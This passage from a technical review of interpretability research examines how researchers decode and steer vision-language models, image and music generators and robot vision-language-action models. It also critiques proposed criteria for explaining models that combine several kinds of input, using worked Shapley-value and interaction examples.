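After this step, only a token's difference from other tokens of its kind matters. The three models then scored roughly 50 to 80 per cent in all layers. The average of 68 per cent comes from the original scores, so it probably understates what the corrected method can do.

### Attention heads that read print

In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (September 2026), Feucht, Krojer and colleagues found a different way to get words from visual tokens. They began with optical character recognition (OCR), the task of reading printed text in a picture. OCR is convenient because the printed letters b-i-r-d have one right answer, while a photograph of a bird could reasonably yield "animal", "feathers" or "small".

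The researchers placed random English words on photographs and asked four models to transcribe them. They applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head and recorded the probability of the printed word. When they replaced the outputs of the top-scoring 10 per cent of heads with average values, the models could no longer do the task. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in late layers reduced performance less.

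These heads turned out to do more than read. When the researchers forced them to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "feathers", and when they pointed them at a branch, it answered "branch". Feucht and colleagues therefore combined the heads into a single table of weights. Each head has a value matrix $W_V$ and an output matrix $W_O$, whose product determines what the head adds to the residual stream when it attends to a token. Summing the products over the selected heads gives a matrix $M$, which can be applied to a visual token at any layer before the usual logit lens:

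$$M=\sum_{\text{heads}}W_VW_O,\qquad p=\text{softmax}(\text{LN}(hM)\,W_U)$$

This verbalization lens produced meaningful words from the point where visual tokens enter the language model, despite the modality gap reported for early layers. It could also be quite precise. In one picture, the English word "phone" matched both a mobile phone and a landline, while a Chinese word for mobile phones matched only the mobile.

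When GPT-5 judged it in the same way, the verbalization lens did about as well as LatentLens on three models and 40.5 points better on LLaVA-NeXT-34B. But LLaVA-NeXT-34B is one of the models that hubs affect, and the comparison was made before the correction, so much of that advantage may disappear. The two studies share an author, Benno Krojer, but they reach the same conclusion about early layers by different methods.

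### What has no word

A lens that returns words can only show what words can express. With LatentLens, nouns made up 45 to 50 per cent of the matches, colour words 3 to 6 per cent, and words for shape and texture less than 1 per cent each. This is partly because the phrases in Visual Genome mostly name objects. But there is also no everyday word for "slightly left of centre, near the bottom", or for the layout of furniture in a room, and a word such as "brown" covers many shades.

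Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vocabulary*, published in November, looked for such information without using the vocabulary. They gave 740 photographs to Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B and collected the activations of the visual tokens at every layer. They then used independent component analysis, which treats each activation, after subtracting the average, as a mixture of directions $a_i$ with strengths $s_i$:

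$$h\approx\sum_i s_i a_i$$

The procedure uses no labels and chooses the directions so that the strengths are as statistically independent as possible. The researchers then looked at the 100 visual tokens with the highest strength for each direction and checked what the corresponding patches had in common.

Some directions corresponded to objects, such as broccoli or zebras. Others corresponded to positions, and the strongest tokens for each were all near the same part of their pictures, such as the upper left or lower right. The researchers also show directions for black regions on different kinds of object, but they did not measure how common colour directions were. Object directions were common in the early layers of all three models and rarer in the middle ones. They became more common again in the later layers of Gemma and LLaVA but stayed rare in those of Qwen3-VL, where position directions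 became much more common. The logit lens usually gives its best results in later layers, but a researcher who used only the logit lens on those layers of Qwen3-VL could miss much of what the activations contain.

Kitano and colleagues tested only one aspect of layout, the position of single tokens. A change in the number of directions doesn't mean that a model has gained or lost information, because the count leaves out any information spread over several directions.

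Shapes without names are a sharper test. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) marked a shape in one picture and asked models to find the same shape among four in another. With familiar shapes such as stars and circles, Qwen3-VL-2B was right 97.3 per cent of the time when it wrote out its reasoning. With random squiggles, it was right 29.0 per cent of the time when it answered directly, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and reasoning did not help. Yet the researchers could pick the right squiggle 74.2 per cent of the time by comparing the model's activations. The information was present, but the logit lens, which reads activations as words, gave little sign of it. In Gemma 3, it returned "star" for a star and "legs" for part of a squiggle.

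Teaching the model a name for each squiggle raised its accuracy to 62.8 per cent when the names were meaningless strings and 86.0 per cent when they were words for ordinary objects, such as "cup". Training it to compare squiggles without naming them raised its accuracy on new squiggles to 98.7 per cent. It also did almost as well or better on simple mazes, which it had never seen in training. The logit lens distinguished the shapes less well in this model than in the one trained with object names, although this model answered more accurately. So visual information can be useful to a model without becoming easier to put into words.

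### Does the model use what a reader can name?

Conversely, a word found in a visual token may have no effect on the model's answer. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the words found by LatentLens influence a model's output, and Kitano and colleagues did not test this for their directions. Both studies show what information is available in the activations.

Neo and colleagues tested whether LLaVA uses the information in an object's visual tokens. They replaced those tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of 576, with an average token. The model then left the object out of 72 per cent of the descriptions that had previously mentioned it. When they replaced 40 random tokens instead, it left the object out of only 2 per cent. The object's tokens clearly mattered, but replacing them removes everything they contain, so the experiment doesn't show that the model used the particular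 information that was decoded as a word.

In a picture of apples, the logit lens produced number words for patches of the background, as if the model had stored a count there. Replacing those patches' tokens did not change the description, and the number words still appeared afterwards. The description therefore did not depend on those tokens, even though their content could be read out in words. Fan and colleagues similarly found that removing the tokens that had no image-specific content did not reduce accuracy.

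Feucht and colleagues came closer to testing a particular word. They used an approximate inverse of $M$ to find the direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept. For every visual token, they measured how much of the old concept's direction $v_{\text{old}}$ it contained, removed that amount and added the new concept's direction $v_{\text{new}}$:

$$\lambda=\frac{h\cdot v_{\text{old}}}{\lVert v_{\text{old}}\rVert^2},\qquad h'=h-\lambda v_{\text{old}}+\alpha\lambda v_{\text{new}}$$

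Tokens without the old concept have a $\lambda$ near zero and hardly change. After the researchers replaced "ant" with "iPod", Qwen3-VL-2B described an iPod with a glossy, reddish-brown finish resting on a plant stem. After they replaced "tractor" with "revolver", Qwen3-VL-8B described a revolver modified to look like a classic car, a modification that explained the wheels and number plate still in the picture. Tests on 256 images confirmed that such edits can change a description's subject while leaving much of the rest intact.

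This is good evidence that the directions affect what the Qwen3-VL models write. The edits worked best when $\alpha$ was greater than 1, and the published examples use 4 or 5, which made the new concept stronger than the one it replaced. The edits also seem to change an object's name more than its appearance. For example, a snowshoe hare became a "Snowshoe cucumber", and the iPod kept the ant's colour.

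A concept that can affect a model's output may still play no part in a particular answer. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied questions about the colour, material or shape of an object in a photograph. If a model says that a red traffic light is green, it may have failed to register the colour, or registered red but not used it. The researchers applied the logit lens to the visual tokens for the object and checked whether "red" ranked above other colours. They trained a simple classifier on these rankings across all layers, and used a second, attention-based classifier to check that the model had located the object.

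The classifiers found the right evidence in 84.4 per cent of the errors made by LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0 per cent of those made by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Since classifiers can be wrong, the researchers also calculated a lower bound. Let $m$ be the share of errors in which they found no evidence, and $m_{\text{noisy}}$ the share after adding noise to the object. If the classifiers miss evidence that is truly absent at least as often as they miss it in the noisy pictures, then

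$$\text{share of errors with unused evidence}\geq 1-\frac{m}{m_{\text{noisy}}}$$

This gives at least 77.5 per cent for LLaVA and 61.0 per cent for Qwen, provided the assumption holds.

Veikherman and colleagues then increased the attention from text tokens to the object. This corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors in which they had found the evidence, compared with 12 per cent of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, but most of the errors in the first group remained.

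## What changes when the model produces pictures, sound or robot movements?

A vision-language model takes in photographs but answers in words, so researchers can measure how a change inside it affects the score of a particular word. Image generators and many robot models don't output words. If someone asks an image generator for a white stop sign and gets a red one, "Why red rather than white?" is a clear question, but the model never computed a score for "red" that a researcher could trace back.

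### From noise to a picture

Most leading image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to a picture $x_0$,

$$x_t=x_0+\sigma_t\,\varepsilon$$

where $\sigma_t$ sets the amount, and a network learns to estimate the noise from the noisy picture. To make a new picture, the program starts with nothing but noise. The network estimates the noise, the program removes part of it, and the cycle repeats until a clean picture is left. Stable Diffusion, an open model, often takes 50 such steps, while a fast version of FLUX.1 takes four. These models work on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

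The prompt has an influence at every step, because the network's layers attend to its tokens. Many systems strengthen this influence through guidance. At each step, the network makes one estimate with the prompt, $\varepsilon_c$, and another with an empty prompt, $\varepsilon_\varnothing$. The program combines the two:

$$\hat{\varepsilon}=\varepsilon_\varnothing+w\,(\varepsilon_c-\varepsilon_\varnothing)$$

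With $w=7.5$, for example, the prompt's effect on the estimate becomes 7.5 times as large.

To explain the red sign, a researcher has to find where in this process the red came from. FLUX.1 divides a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 regions and passes them through 57 layers at each of the four steps, which gives 233,472 combinations of step, region and layer. The model has no unembedding matrix to turn the activation at any of these into words. The closest equivalent to the logit lens is looking at the model's current estimate of the finished picture, but at the first step this estimate shows nothing recognisable.

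### When layout and style are fixed

The activations contain more than that estimate shows. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at the first, middle and last steps. To name the features, they used other software to outline the objects in finished pictures made from 40,000 prompts. They labelled a feature "apple" if the area where it was active matched the outlines of apples closely enough.

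They then used the labelled features to predict where objects would appear in pictures from 5,000 new prompts. The score was the area shared by the predicted and actual outlines, divided by the total area they covered. It was already about 0.26 at the first step, which is the score two equally large outlines get when they share about 41 per cent of their area. The layout was therefore roughly readable before the picture was visible. By the middle step, the predictions were nearly as good as they would get.

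To test whether these features affect the picture, Tinaz and colleagues strengthened the features for a bee, a book or a dog in one quarter of the picture and suppressed them elsewhere. This moved the object to the chosen quarter when done in the early steps, but not in the middle steps. In one middle-step case, a teacup in the chosen quarter turned into a book while the original book stayed where it was. Strengthening a style feature, "cartoon", in the early steps changed the layout without making the picture look like a cartoon. In the middle steps it produced the cartoon look without changing the layout, and in the last steps it changed only fine texture.

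*DifFRACT* traces circuits in FLUX.1 and finds a similar pattern, using attribution graphs for 20 image features at each of the four steps. At the first step, the part of the network that processes the prompt accounted for 89.9 per cent of the influence in the graphs, but by the last step its share had fallen to 5.4 per cent. Suppressing the prompt's features for a cat during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2 per cent of pictures, while suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it. The timing depends on the model, however. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the prompt's share was still about 36 per cent at the last matched step.

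The same study offers an explanation for the red stop sign. One feature in FLUX.1 is active on red areas of any object. In its graph, features on the words "stop sign" increased the red feature's activity more than features for "white" reduced it. The researchers tested this on eight prompts for objects in unusual colours, with 30 pictures per prompt. The model used the requested colour in 36.2 per cent of the pictures. Suppressing the red feature raised this to 56.2 per cent, and also suppressing three text features from the graph raised it to 82.1 per cent.

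This supports the explanation, but a simpler method did almost as well. Choosing the three extra features because they tended to be active at the same time as the red one gave 76.7 per cent, and the difference could be due to chance. The features chosen using the graph destroyed the object less often, in 13.8 per cent of pictures compared with 21.7 per cent for the simpler method. They still destroyed the blue strawberry every time, perhaps because a strawberry needs to be red to be recognisable.

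Each graph explains the activity of one feature at one layer, region and step, not a whole picture. For image features, the other features in the graph accounted for only 46 per cent of that activity on average. Much of the rest came from transcoder errors and from parts of the graph that the researchers left out to save computation.

### One feature over many steps

If a researcher trains a separate autoencoder for each step, it is unclear whether a feature at step 10 is the same as one at step 20. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, instead define a feature as a path through the whole process. They recorded activations from Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six moments. Most of each activation is predictable from the one before, so an ordinary autoencoder would spend its features on content that is merely carried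 forward. They therefore fitted a linear prediction and kept what it missed:

$$r_i=a_i-(W_i\,a_{i-1}+b_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation at moment $i$, and $W_i$ and $b_i$ are the fitted weights. The autoencoder learns from the first activation and all the remainders $r_i$ together, so a feature can show when something new appeared.

To test this, the researchers switched the prompt partway through, for instance from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known moments. They then inferred the moment of the switch from when the five features whose activity changed most are normally active. They were right in 60 per cent of 1,160 cases, compared with 25 per cent for guessing and 25 per cent for an autoencoder trained on the raw activations. The method can therefore often be used to identify when a change happened, but not what it was. Yeung and colleagues do not settle what the features mean or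 whether they cause anything.

### Sounds without names

Some generators, such as Meta's music model MusicGen, do produce tokens one after another, much as a language model does. But each MusicGen token stands for about 20 milliseconds of sound, too little for a listener to recognise anything. Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, therefore averaged each feature's activity over clips of about 10 seconds and described the feature by the ten clips that activated it most. Image tokens would raise the same difficulty, because a token for a small patch means little by itself.

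Some features matched familiar categories, such as taiko drums or baroque harpsichord. Others responded to sounds that were clearly alike but had no standard name, including wavering bell-like tones and single notes held by any instrument. The researchers used software to propose labels for these features, but a label such as "oscillating bell-like timbres" leaves out most of what a listener hears in the clips. Playing the clips may explain such a feature better than a written description.

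Researchers added a feature's direction to the model's activations while it composed a "simple melody". This brought the melody closer to the feature's clips for 15 to 35 per cent of features, depending on the autoencoder. In a listening test, ten people chose which of three melodies best matched an example of the feature. They picked the melody steered with the feature 66 times out of 100, and picked the unsteered melody and the one steered in a random direction 17 times each. The listening test used features from the 50 that were easiest to steer, so it shows only that some features affect the music.

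Diffusion models also generate music. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) linked features to measurable properties of sound and used them to follow how pitch, timbre and loudness develop as the music model DiffRhythm generates a piece. This approach avoids the problem of naming features, but it covers only the properties that researchers choose to measure.

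### Models that move a robot

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket", and returns movements for a robot arm. OpenVLA, an open model, writes each movement as seven tokens, each of which selects one of 256 values. Others, such as π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence and GR00T from NVIDIA, add a second network called an action expert. It starts from random numbers $x_0$ and turns them into a series of movements $x_1$ over several passes, much as a diffusion model makes a picture. In training, it sees mixtures of the two,

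$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$$

and learns to predict $x_1-x_0$, the direction from the noise to the movements that a person demonstrated. The robot carries out some of the movements, the camera records the result, and the model runs again.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that the usual interpretability tools depend on seven convenient properties of text-only transformers. Robot models lack between two and six of these properties, depending on their design, and the guide draws a caution for researchers from each one. The table lists five of the properties, with examples of how robot models lack them.

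| Convenience in a language model | In a robot model |
|---|---|
| One residual stream | In π0.5, the language model and the action expert have separate streams, with activations of 2,048 and 1,024 numbers |
| One unembedding matrix | Continuous movements have no vocabulary |
| Layers of the same kind | GR00T's action module alternates between two kinds of attention |
| One forward pass for each output | The action expert refines a series of movements over several passes |
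| A target token that can be checked | Whether a movement was right may only become clear many movements later |

The guide's main warning is that the tools keep producing plausible numbers after those numbers have lost their meaning, because the calculations don't depend on the conditions that made the results meaningful. For example, the logit lens ranks words for any activation of the right length, including one that serves only to move a robot arm.

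Low reconstruction error can mislead in the same way. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on layer 16 of OpenVLA that reproduced 99.9 per cent of the variation in the activations. When they replaced the original activations with these reconstructions, the robot's success rate in simulated household tasks fell from 68 per cent to zero. Small errors had changed which of the 256 movement values the model selected. The arm typically stopped moving and never restarted, because the camera image no longer changed. The same replacement hardly affected π0.5, whose movements are continuous.

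Words can still be useful for robot models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) compared activations in the feed-forward networks of OpenVLA and π0 with word embeddings, and found directions that correspond to speed and to which way the robot moves. Changing these altered how the robots moved in simulation and on a real arm. How well such methods work depends on the model's design. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues) used linear methods to recover features of the robot's actions, accurately from π0.5 but only poorly from OpenVLA.

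### Does the robot follow its instructions?

A robot that puts the soup in the basket may have understood the instruction, or it may have done what it usually does in that kitchen. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026), Wulff and Cangelosi examined this in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and changed the instruction in five ways: using a synonym, using a more general word, reversing a direction (such as "right" for "left"), naming an object that wasn't in the scene, or removing the instruction. They then looked for the layers of the action expert where each change made a difference.

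Empty instructions and reversed directions strongly affected both models' predicted movements, while rewording the instruction or naming an object that was not there had much less effect. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym, which suggests that the model made little use of the object's name. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every predicted movement with the original demonstration, so their results show whether language influenced the movement, but not whether the model interpreted the instruction correctly. They also did not have the robot carry out the altered instructions.

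Most of their layer-by-layer results come from attribution patching, a shortcut that estimates the effect of activation patching from a gradient:

$$\text{effect}\approx(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{changed}})\cdot\nabla M$$

where $a_{\text{clean}}$ and $a_{\text{changed}}$ are a layer's activations with the original and the altered instruction, and $M$ is the error in the predicted movement. When they checked the shortcut against real patching on some of the layers, the two agreed closely for GR00T, with a correlation of 0.946. For π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, which is close to none. With reversed directions, the shortcut gave π0.5 its largest positive effect, while real patching gave a negative one. The estimates for π0.5 looked no less orderly than those for GR00T, so this is a clear case of the problem that the *Hitchhiker's Guide* describes. A comparison of the activations themselves,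 which needs no gradient, also found that π0.5 responded mainly to empty and reversed instructions. That part of the result is safer than the claims about particular layers.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested how robots act when their instructions are altered, mostly in simulation. Where the scene left several goals open, removing the instruction cut the success rate of the robot-control model π0.5 from 92.6 per cent to 5.8 per cent. Where the scene made the goal clearer, the rate fell less, from 91.0 per cent to 31.6 per cent. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials. Yet a simple classifier could tell from the late activations of every model which kind of instruction it had received, with over 99 per cent accuracy. The models encoded the instruction, but it often had little effect on their actions, much as vision-language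 models can encode a colour and still get it wrong in their answers.

### Replaying one task in another scene

If the instruction has so little effect, the movement might depend on the objects in view or on locations the model learned in training. Grant and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities. They recorded the action expert's activations while π0.5 carried out one task. Then they gave π0.5 a second task in a different scene and replaced the action expert's activations in layers 16 and 17 with the recorded ones at every moment.

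To score the result, they compared the robot's movement $a_t$ with its movements in the normal runs of the first task, $a_t^A$, and the second, $a_t^B$:

$$\Delta_t=\cos(a_t,a_t^A)-\cos(a_t,a_t^B)$$

A positive value means the movement was more like the first task. Excluding near ties, π0.5 followed the first task 99.6 per cent of the time across 1,968 episodes. Grant and colleagues describe this as a share of episodes, although their formula compares single moments. The latest version of the study covers more than 420,000 runs across five vision-language-action models and a control model that takes no instructions.

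| Model | Injected episodes | Movement closer to the first task | Second task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0.0% |

For X-VLA, 60 per cent of the moments were near ties, so its score reflects a minority of its movements. In GR00T and SmolVLA, the injection ruined the second task without reliably restoring the first. In an earlier version, Grant and colleagues covered only three models and wrote that vision dominated "completely". Results from the wider set of models have weakened that conclusion.

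Grant and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 for a real robot arm. When they instructed the arm to put a soft toy in a bowl but injected the activations for stacking blocks, it stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 trials. When they swapped the two tasks, it moved the toy in 18 of 26. Without the injection, it never did the wrong task. They then shifted the injected task's target object by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm reached for the object's old position and either picked up the wrong block or grasped nothing.

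From this, Grant and colleagues conclude that the model has learned movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace, and that this explains why such robots fail when someone moves an object by a few centimetres. The experiment is weaker evidence for that conclusion than the 99.6 per cent figure makes it seem. Layers 16 and 17 are the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert (numbered from 0), so very little computation follows them. Replacing their activations at every moment is therefore close to playing back recorded movements, which would miss a displaced object whether the model had originally worked them out from the scene or recalled them from training. When the activations were not replaced, the real arm reached for the object in its new position. The results show that activations in these layers specify a particular movement and not a general goal such as "pick up the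 toy". Other evidence, such as the failures after small changes in position, is needed to tell whether the earlier layers work out that movement from the scene or recall it from training.

### Events instead of words

People still need labels to understand the features in a robot model. Jin and colleagues take the labels from what the robot does. They first approximate the path of its gripper with straight lines, using as few points as possible while staying within a fixed distance of the whole path. These points tend to fall where the movement changes, such as where the arm reaches a bowl or lets go of it. They then group points from different runs of a task if the camera images, arm and gripper positions, and timing are similar. A group counts as an event if it occurs in at least half of the runs.

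Next, they check how each feature's activity changes around each event. A feature scores high if its activity spikes or switches on or off at the event. A vision-language model can describe the event in words, such as "grasp" or "release", but these descriptions don't affect the score.

The test is to change a feature while the robot works. If $z_i$ is the feature's activity and $d_i$ its direction, the researchers replace the activation $h$ with

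$$h'=h+(\alpha-1)\,z_i d_i$$

so that $\alpha=0$ removes the feature and $\alpha=2$ doubles it. In OpenVLA's last layer, removing one of the features that best matched events lowered the success rate from 68.0 per cent to 48.8 on average. Removing features that were simply very active lowered it to about 64 per cent, and removing random ones had no clear effect. The timing of a feature's activity therefore helped to identify features that mattered. In π0.5, however, single features in the language model hardly mattered, while removing almost any highly ranked feature from the action expert stopped the robot from completing its tasks, whether or not the ranking used events.

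Smaller changes could alter a movement without ruining it. Multiplying one feature in π0.5's action expert by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher on average, and another feature added 7.2 centimetres in a different task, with every trial successful. But the researchers had picked one of these two features at random, so its effect was unrelated to the events. On a real arm, changing selected features affected how closely the arm approached the red or yellow chips named in the instruction, but did not reliably control which colour it chose.

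Unlike the label "Texas", which describes what a feature represents, an event label such as "grasp" identifies when a feature's activity changes. A feature that becomes active as the gripper closes could be labelled "grasp" whether it causes the grip, registers contact with the object or prepares the lift. Jin and colleagues accept that the meaning of individual features remains unclear. When they removed features linked to events in one task, success fell by almost the same amount in other tasks, so these features probably belong to skills that many tasks share. The method also misses anything that doesn't change the gripper's path, such as an object slipping.

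Events supply an order in time, which Machamer and colleagues consider essential to a mechanism and which a list of named features lacks. But approach, grasp and release are stages of the arm's behaviour, and the model's computation may not divide at the same points. If the robot drops the soup on the floor, an event label can direct an engineer to the features that changed at the moment of release. She would still have to move the basket and change the instruction to learn whether the error came from the model's estimate of the basket's position or from a failure to follow the instruction.

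## What should an explanation show when several kinds of input act together?

An engineer can move the basket or change the robot's instruction and see what each change does, but the robot's movement may also depend on how the scene and the instruction fit together. The hospital's model, which reads both an X-ray and a note, raises the same problem. The usual explanation of such a model is a heatmap of the X-ray next to the note with its important words highlighted. Agarwal objects that this can make it look as if the model used both inputs, even when it relied only on the note. An explanation should show how the inputs jointly influence the output, and Agarwal proposes three criteria for judging whether it does.

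### Agarwal's three criteria

The first criterion is modality influence, which Agarwal names after the economist Clive Granger's test of whether one series of data helps to predict another. A researcher replaces modality $m$, such as the X-ray, with a neutral reference, such as a blank image. If $x$ is the original input and $x_{-m}$ the altered one, the output and the explanation for that modality change by

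$$\Delta f_m=|f(x)-f(x_{-m})|,\qquad \Delta E_m=\lVert E_m(x)-E_m(x_{-m})\rVert$$

The criterion requires constants $\alpha_m>0$ and $\beta_m\geq 0$ such that, for every input,

$$\Delta E_m\geq \alpha_m\,\Delta f_m-\beta_m$$

If removing the X-ray changes the diagnosis a lot, the heatmap must change a lot too. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, a change of 0.8 in the output requires the explanation to change by at least 0.7. A heatmap that stays almost empty while the diagnosis depends on the X-ray would fail this requirement.

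The second criterion, synergistic faithfulness, uses the explanation to decide what to hide. In one test, the researcher keeps only the parts of the X-ray that the heatmap highlights. In the other, she removes only those parts. The note stays intact both times. The explanation passes if

$$|f(x)-f(x_m^{\text{keep}})|\leq\epsilon_m^{\text{keep}},\qquad |f(x)-f(x_m^{\text{remove}})|\geq\epsilon_m^{\text{remove}}$$

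The highlighted parts must be both sufficient and necessary for the diagnosis. If the explanation is a circuit, the researcher tests this by disabling components instead of hiding pixels.

Unified stability, the third criterion, limits how much an explanation may change when an input changes slightly:

$$\lVert E_m(x_m)-E_m(x_m')\rVert\leq L'_m\lVert x_m-x'_m\rVert$$

$$\lVert E_n(x_m+\eta_m)-E_n(x)\rVert\leq L_{n,m}\lVert\eta_m\rVert$$

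The first bound applies to two versions of an input that have the same meaning, such as a note reworded with synonyms. The second limits how much a tiny change $\eta_m$ in one modality can affect the explanation for another. For example, slightly darkening an X-ray should not completely change which words of the note the explanation highlights. The constants $L$ set how much change is acceptable. Agarwal illustrates the problem with a photograph of a white dog beside a bicycle. After a tiny change to the photograph, the model wrote the same caption, but an explanation that scored concepts now ranked "memes" above "puppy" and "labrador".

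### A diagnosis with two inputs

Suppose the model gives "enlarged heart" a score of 0.9 when it has both the X-ray and the note, and 0.1 when it has neither. If either input is enough, the score is also 0.9 with the X-ray alone or the note alone, so removing just one changes nothing. If the model needs both, the score is 0.1 with only one of them, so removing either lowers the score by 0.8.

A common way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and gave SHAP its name. It treats the inputs as players who join a game one at a time, and credits each with what it adds on average over all possible orders. Let $v(I,T)$ be the score with both image and text, $v(I)$ and $v(T)$ the scores with one of them, and $v(\varnothing)$ the score with neither. The image's Shapley value is then

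$$\phi_I=\tfrac12\big[v(I)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(I,T)-v(T)\big]$$

If either input is enough, the X-ray adds 0.8 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. If the model needs both, the X-ray adds nothing when it comes first and 0.8 when it comes second. The average is 0.4 in both cases, and the same is true of the note. What distinguishes the cases is the interaction,

$$\Delta=v(I,T)-v(I)-v(T)+v(\varnothing)$$

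This is the same calculation as for two inputs that mix inside an activation, but applied to the output. It gives $0.9-0.9-0.9+0.1=-0.8$ if either input is enough and $0.9-0.1-0.1+0.1=+0.8$ if both are needed. The table adds two more cases in which the score is also 0.9 with both inputs and 0.1 with neither.

| How the model uses the inputs | X-ray only | Note only | Shapley values (X-ray, note) | Interaction |
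|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4, 0.4 | −0.8 |
| It needs both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4 | +0.8 |
| Their effects add up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0 |
| It ignores the X-ray | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0, 0.8 | 0 |

A radiologist who saw only the Shapley values could not tell the first three cases apart. But if the X-ray turned out to be blurred, the diagnosis would be safe in the first case and worthless in the second. With two inputs, the simplest joint explanation is to show her all four scores, which takes four runs of the model.

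Whether inputs interact, and how strongly, depends on the scale. Suppose each input alone raises the probability of a diagnosis from 0.1 to 0.7, and the two together raise it to 0.98. On the probability scale, the interaction is $-0.32$, which suggests that the inputs partly duplicate each other. But each input multiplies the odds by 21 whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction on the log-odds scale.

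### Do the criteria identify a good explanation?

When the model ignores the X-ray, removing it does not change the output. The influence criterion then requires the heatmap to change by at least $-\beta$, which it always does. A heatmap that highlights the heart on the real X-ray and nothing on a blank one therefore passes, although it shows influence from an input that had none. Agarwal writes that the criterion prevents an explanation from overstating a modality's role, but the inequality sets only a lower bound on the heatmap's change. The criterion is also a real test only if somebody fixes the constants in advance, because a score between 0 and 1 can never change by more than 1, so every explanation passes with $\alpha=\beta=1$.

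Adding an upper bound on $\Delta E_m$ would catch the misleading heatmap, but it would undervalue the inputs when either one is enough. Removing only the X-ray or only the note leaves the score at 0.9, so the bound would allow little credit for either. Removing both lowers the score to 0.1, but no rule that removes one input at a time can detect this drop.

The keep and remove tests have the same limitation because they leave the other modality intact. If the note is enough for the diagnosis, hiding the heart on the X-ray has no effect, so even a correct heatmap fails the remove test. In the same case, a heatmap that highlights nothing passes the keep test. The tests work as intended when the model needs both inputs.

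Stability is easy to achieve, since an explanation that never changes is perfectly stable. The bounds also apply when a small change to the input alters the output. If a slightly darker X-ray changes the diagnosis, a faithful explanation may have to change abruptly too. The photograph of the dog is a fairer test because the caption stayed the same.

There is a more basic problem with how Agarwal writes down the whole explanation:

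$$E(x;f)=\bigcup_{m=1}^{M}E_m(x_m;f)$$

This explains each modality separately and leaves out their interaction, so it could be identical in the first three cases of the table. Agarwal's own objection to placing heatmaps and highlighted words side by side applies to it. The criteria can still rule out some bad explanations, but a joint explanation must also show what the inputs do in combination. Agarwal asks for methods that compute this and cites early attempts.

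### Measuring the interaction

One of these attempts is InterSHAP, which Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*. It expresses the interaction as a share of everything the inputs contribute. For a single case with two inputs, their definition reduces to

$$\text{share}=\frac{|\Delta|}{|v(I)-v(\varnothing)|+|v(T)-v(\varnothing)|+|\Delta|}$$

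In the example, this gives 100 per cent if the model needs both inputs, 33 per cent if either is enough and 0 per cent if their effects add up. The formula leaves out the sign of $\Delta$, so an intermediate share can mean either that the inputs duplicate each other or that they partly depend on each other. The sign is therefore worth reporting too.

Wenderoth and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. When a rule needed both inputs, the measured share was 99.7 per cent, and when one input held all the information, it was 0 per cent. Networks trained on the same data scored 98.0 and 0.2 per cent. When both inputs held the same information, a trained network scored 38.6 per cent, not far from the 33 per cent in the example. A network trained on random data, from which it could learn nothing useful, scored 57.8 per cent. A high share therefore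 shows that a model combines its inputs but doesn't show that it combines them correctly.

Real models may combine their inputs less than people assume. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (Swift, Ye and O'Reilly, 2026) studied models that predict how long patients with a type of brain tumour will survive, using microscope images of the tumour and measurements of gene activity from 575 patients. Across four designs, the interaction accounted for only 3.0 to 4.8 per cent of the models' behaviour, and the share was 3.7 per cent even in a design that multiplies the two inputs together. The designs that predicted survival best had no more interaction than the worst one. The paper's formula counts only half of $\Delta$, so the original definition could give nearly twice these shares, but they would still be small.

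This limits Agarwal's argument against separate explanations. If the combined effect of two inputs is close to the sum of their separate effects, explaining each input separately is adequate and simpler to read. But the researchers used a ready-made image encoder trained only on photographs, and they measured interaction only after converting each input to a single list of numbers. A vision-language model mixes picture and text in every layer, so it may behave differently.

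### What replaces a missing input?

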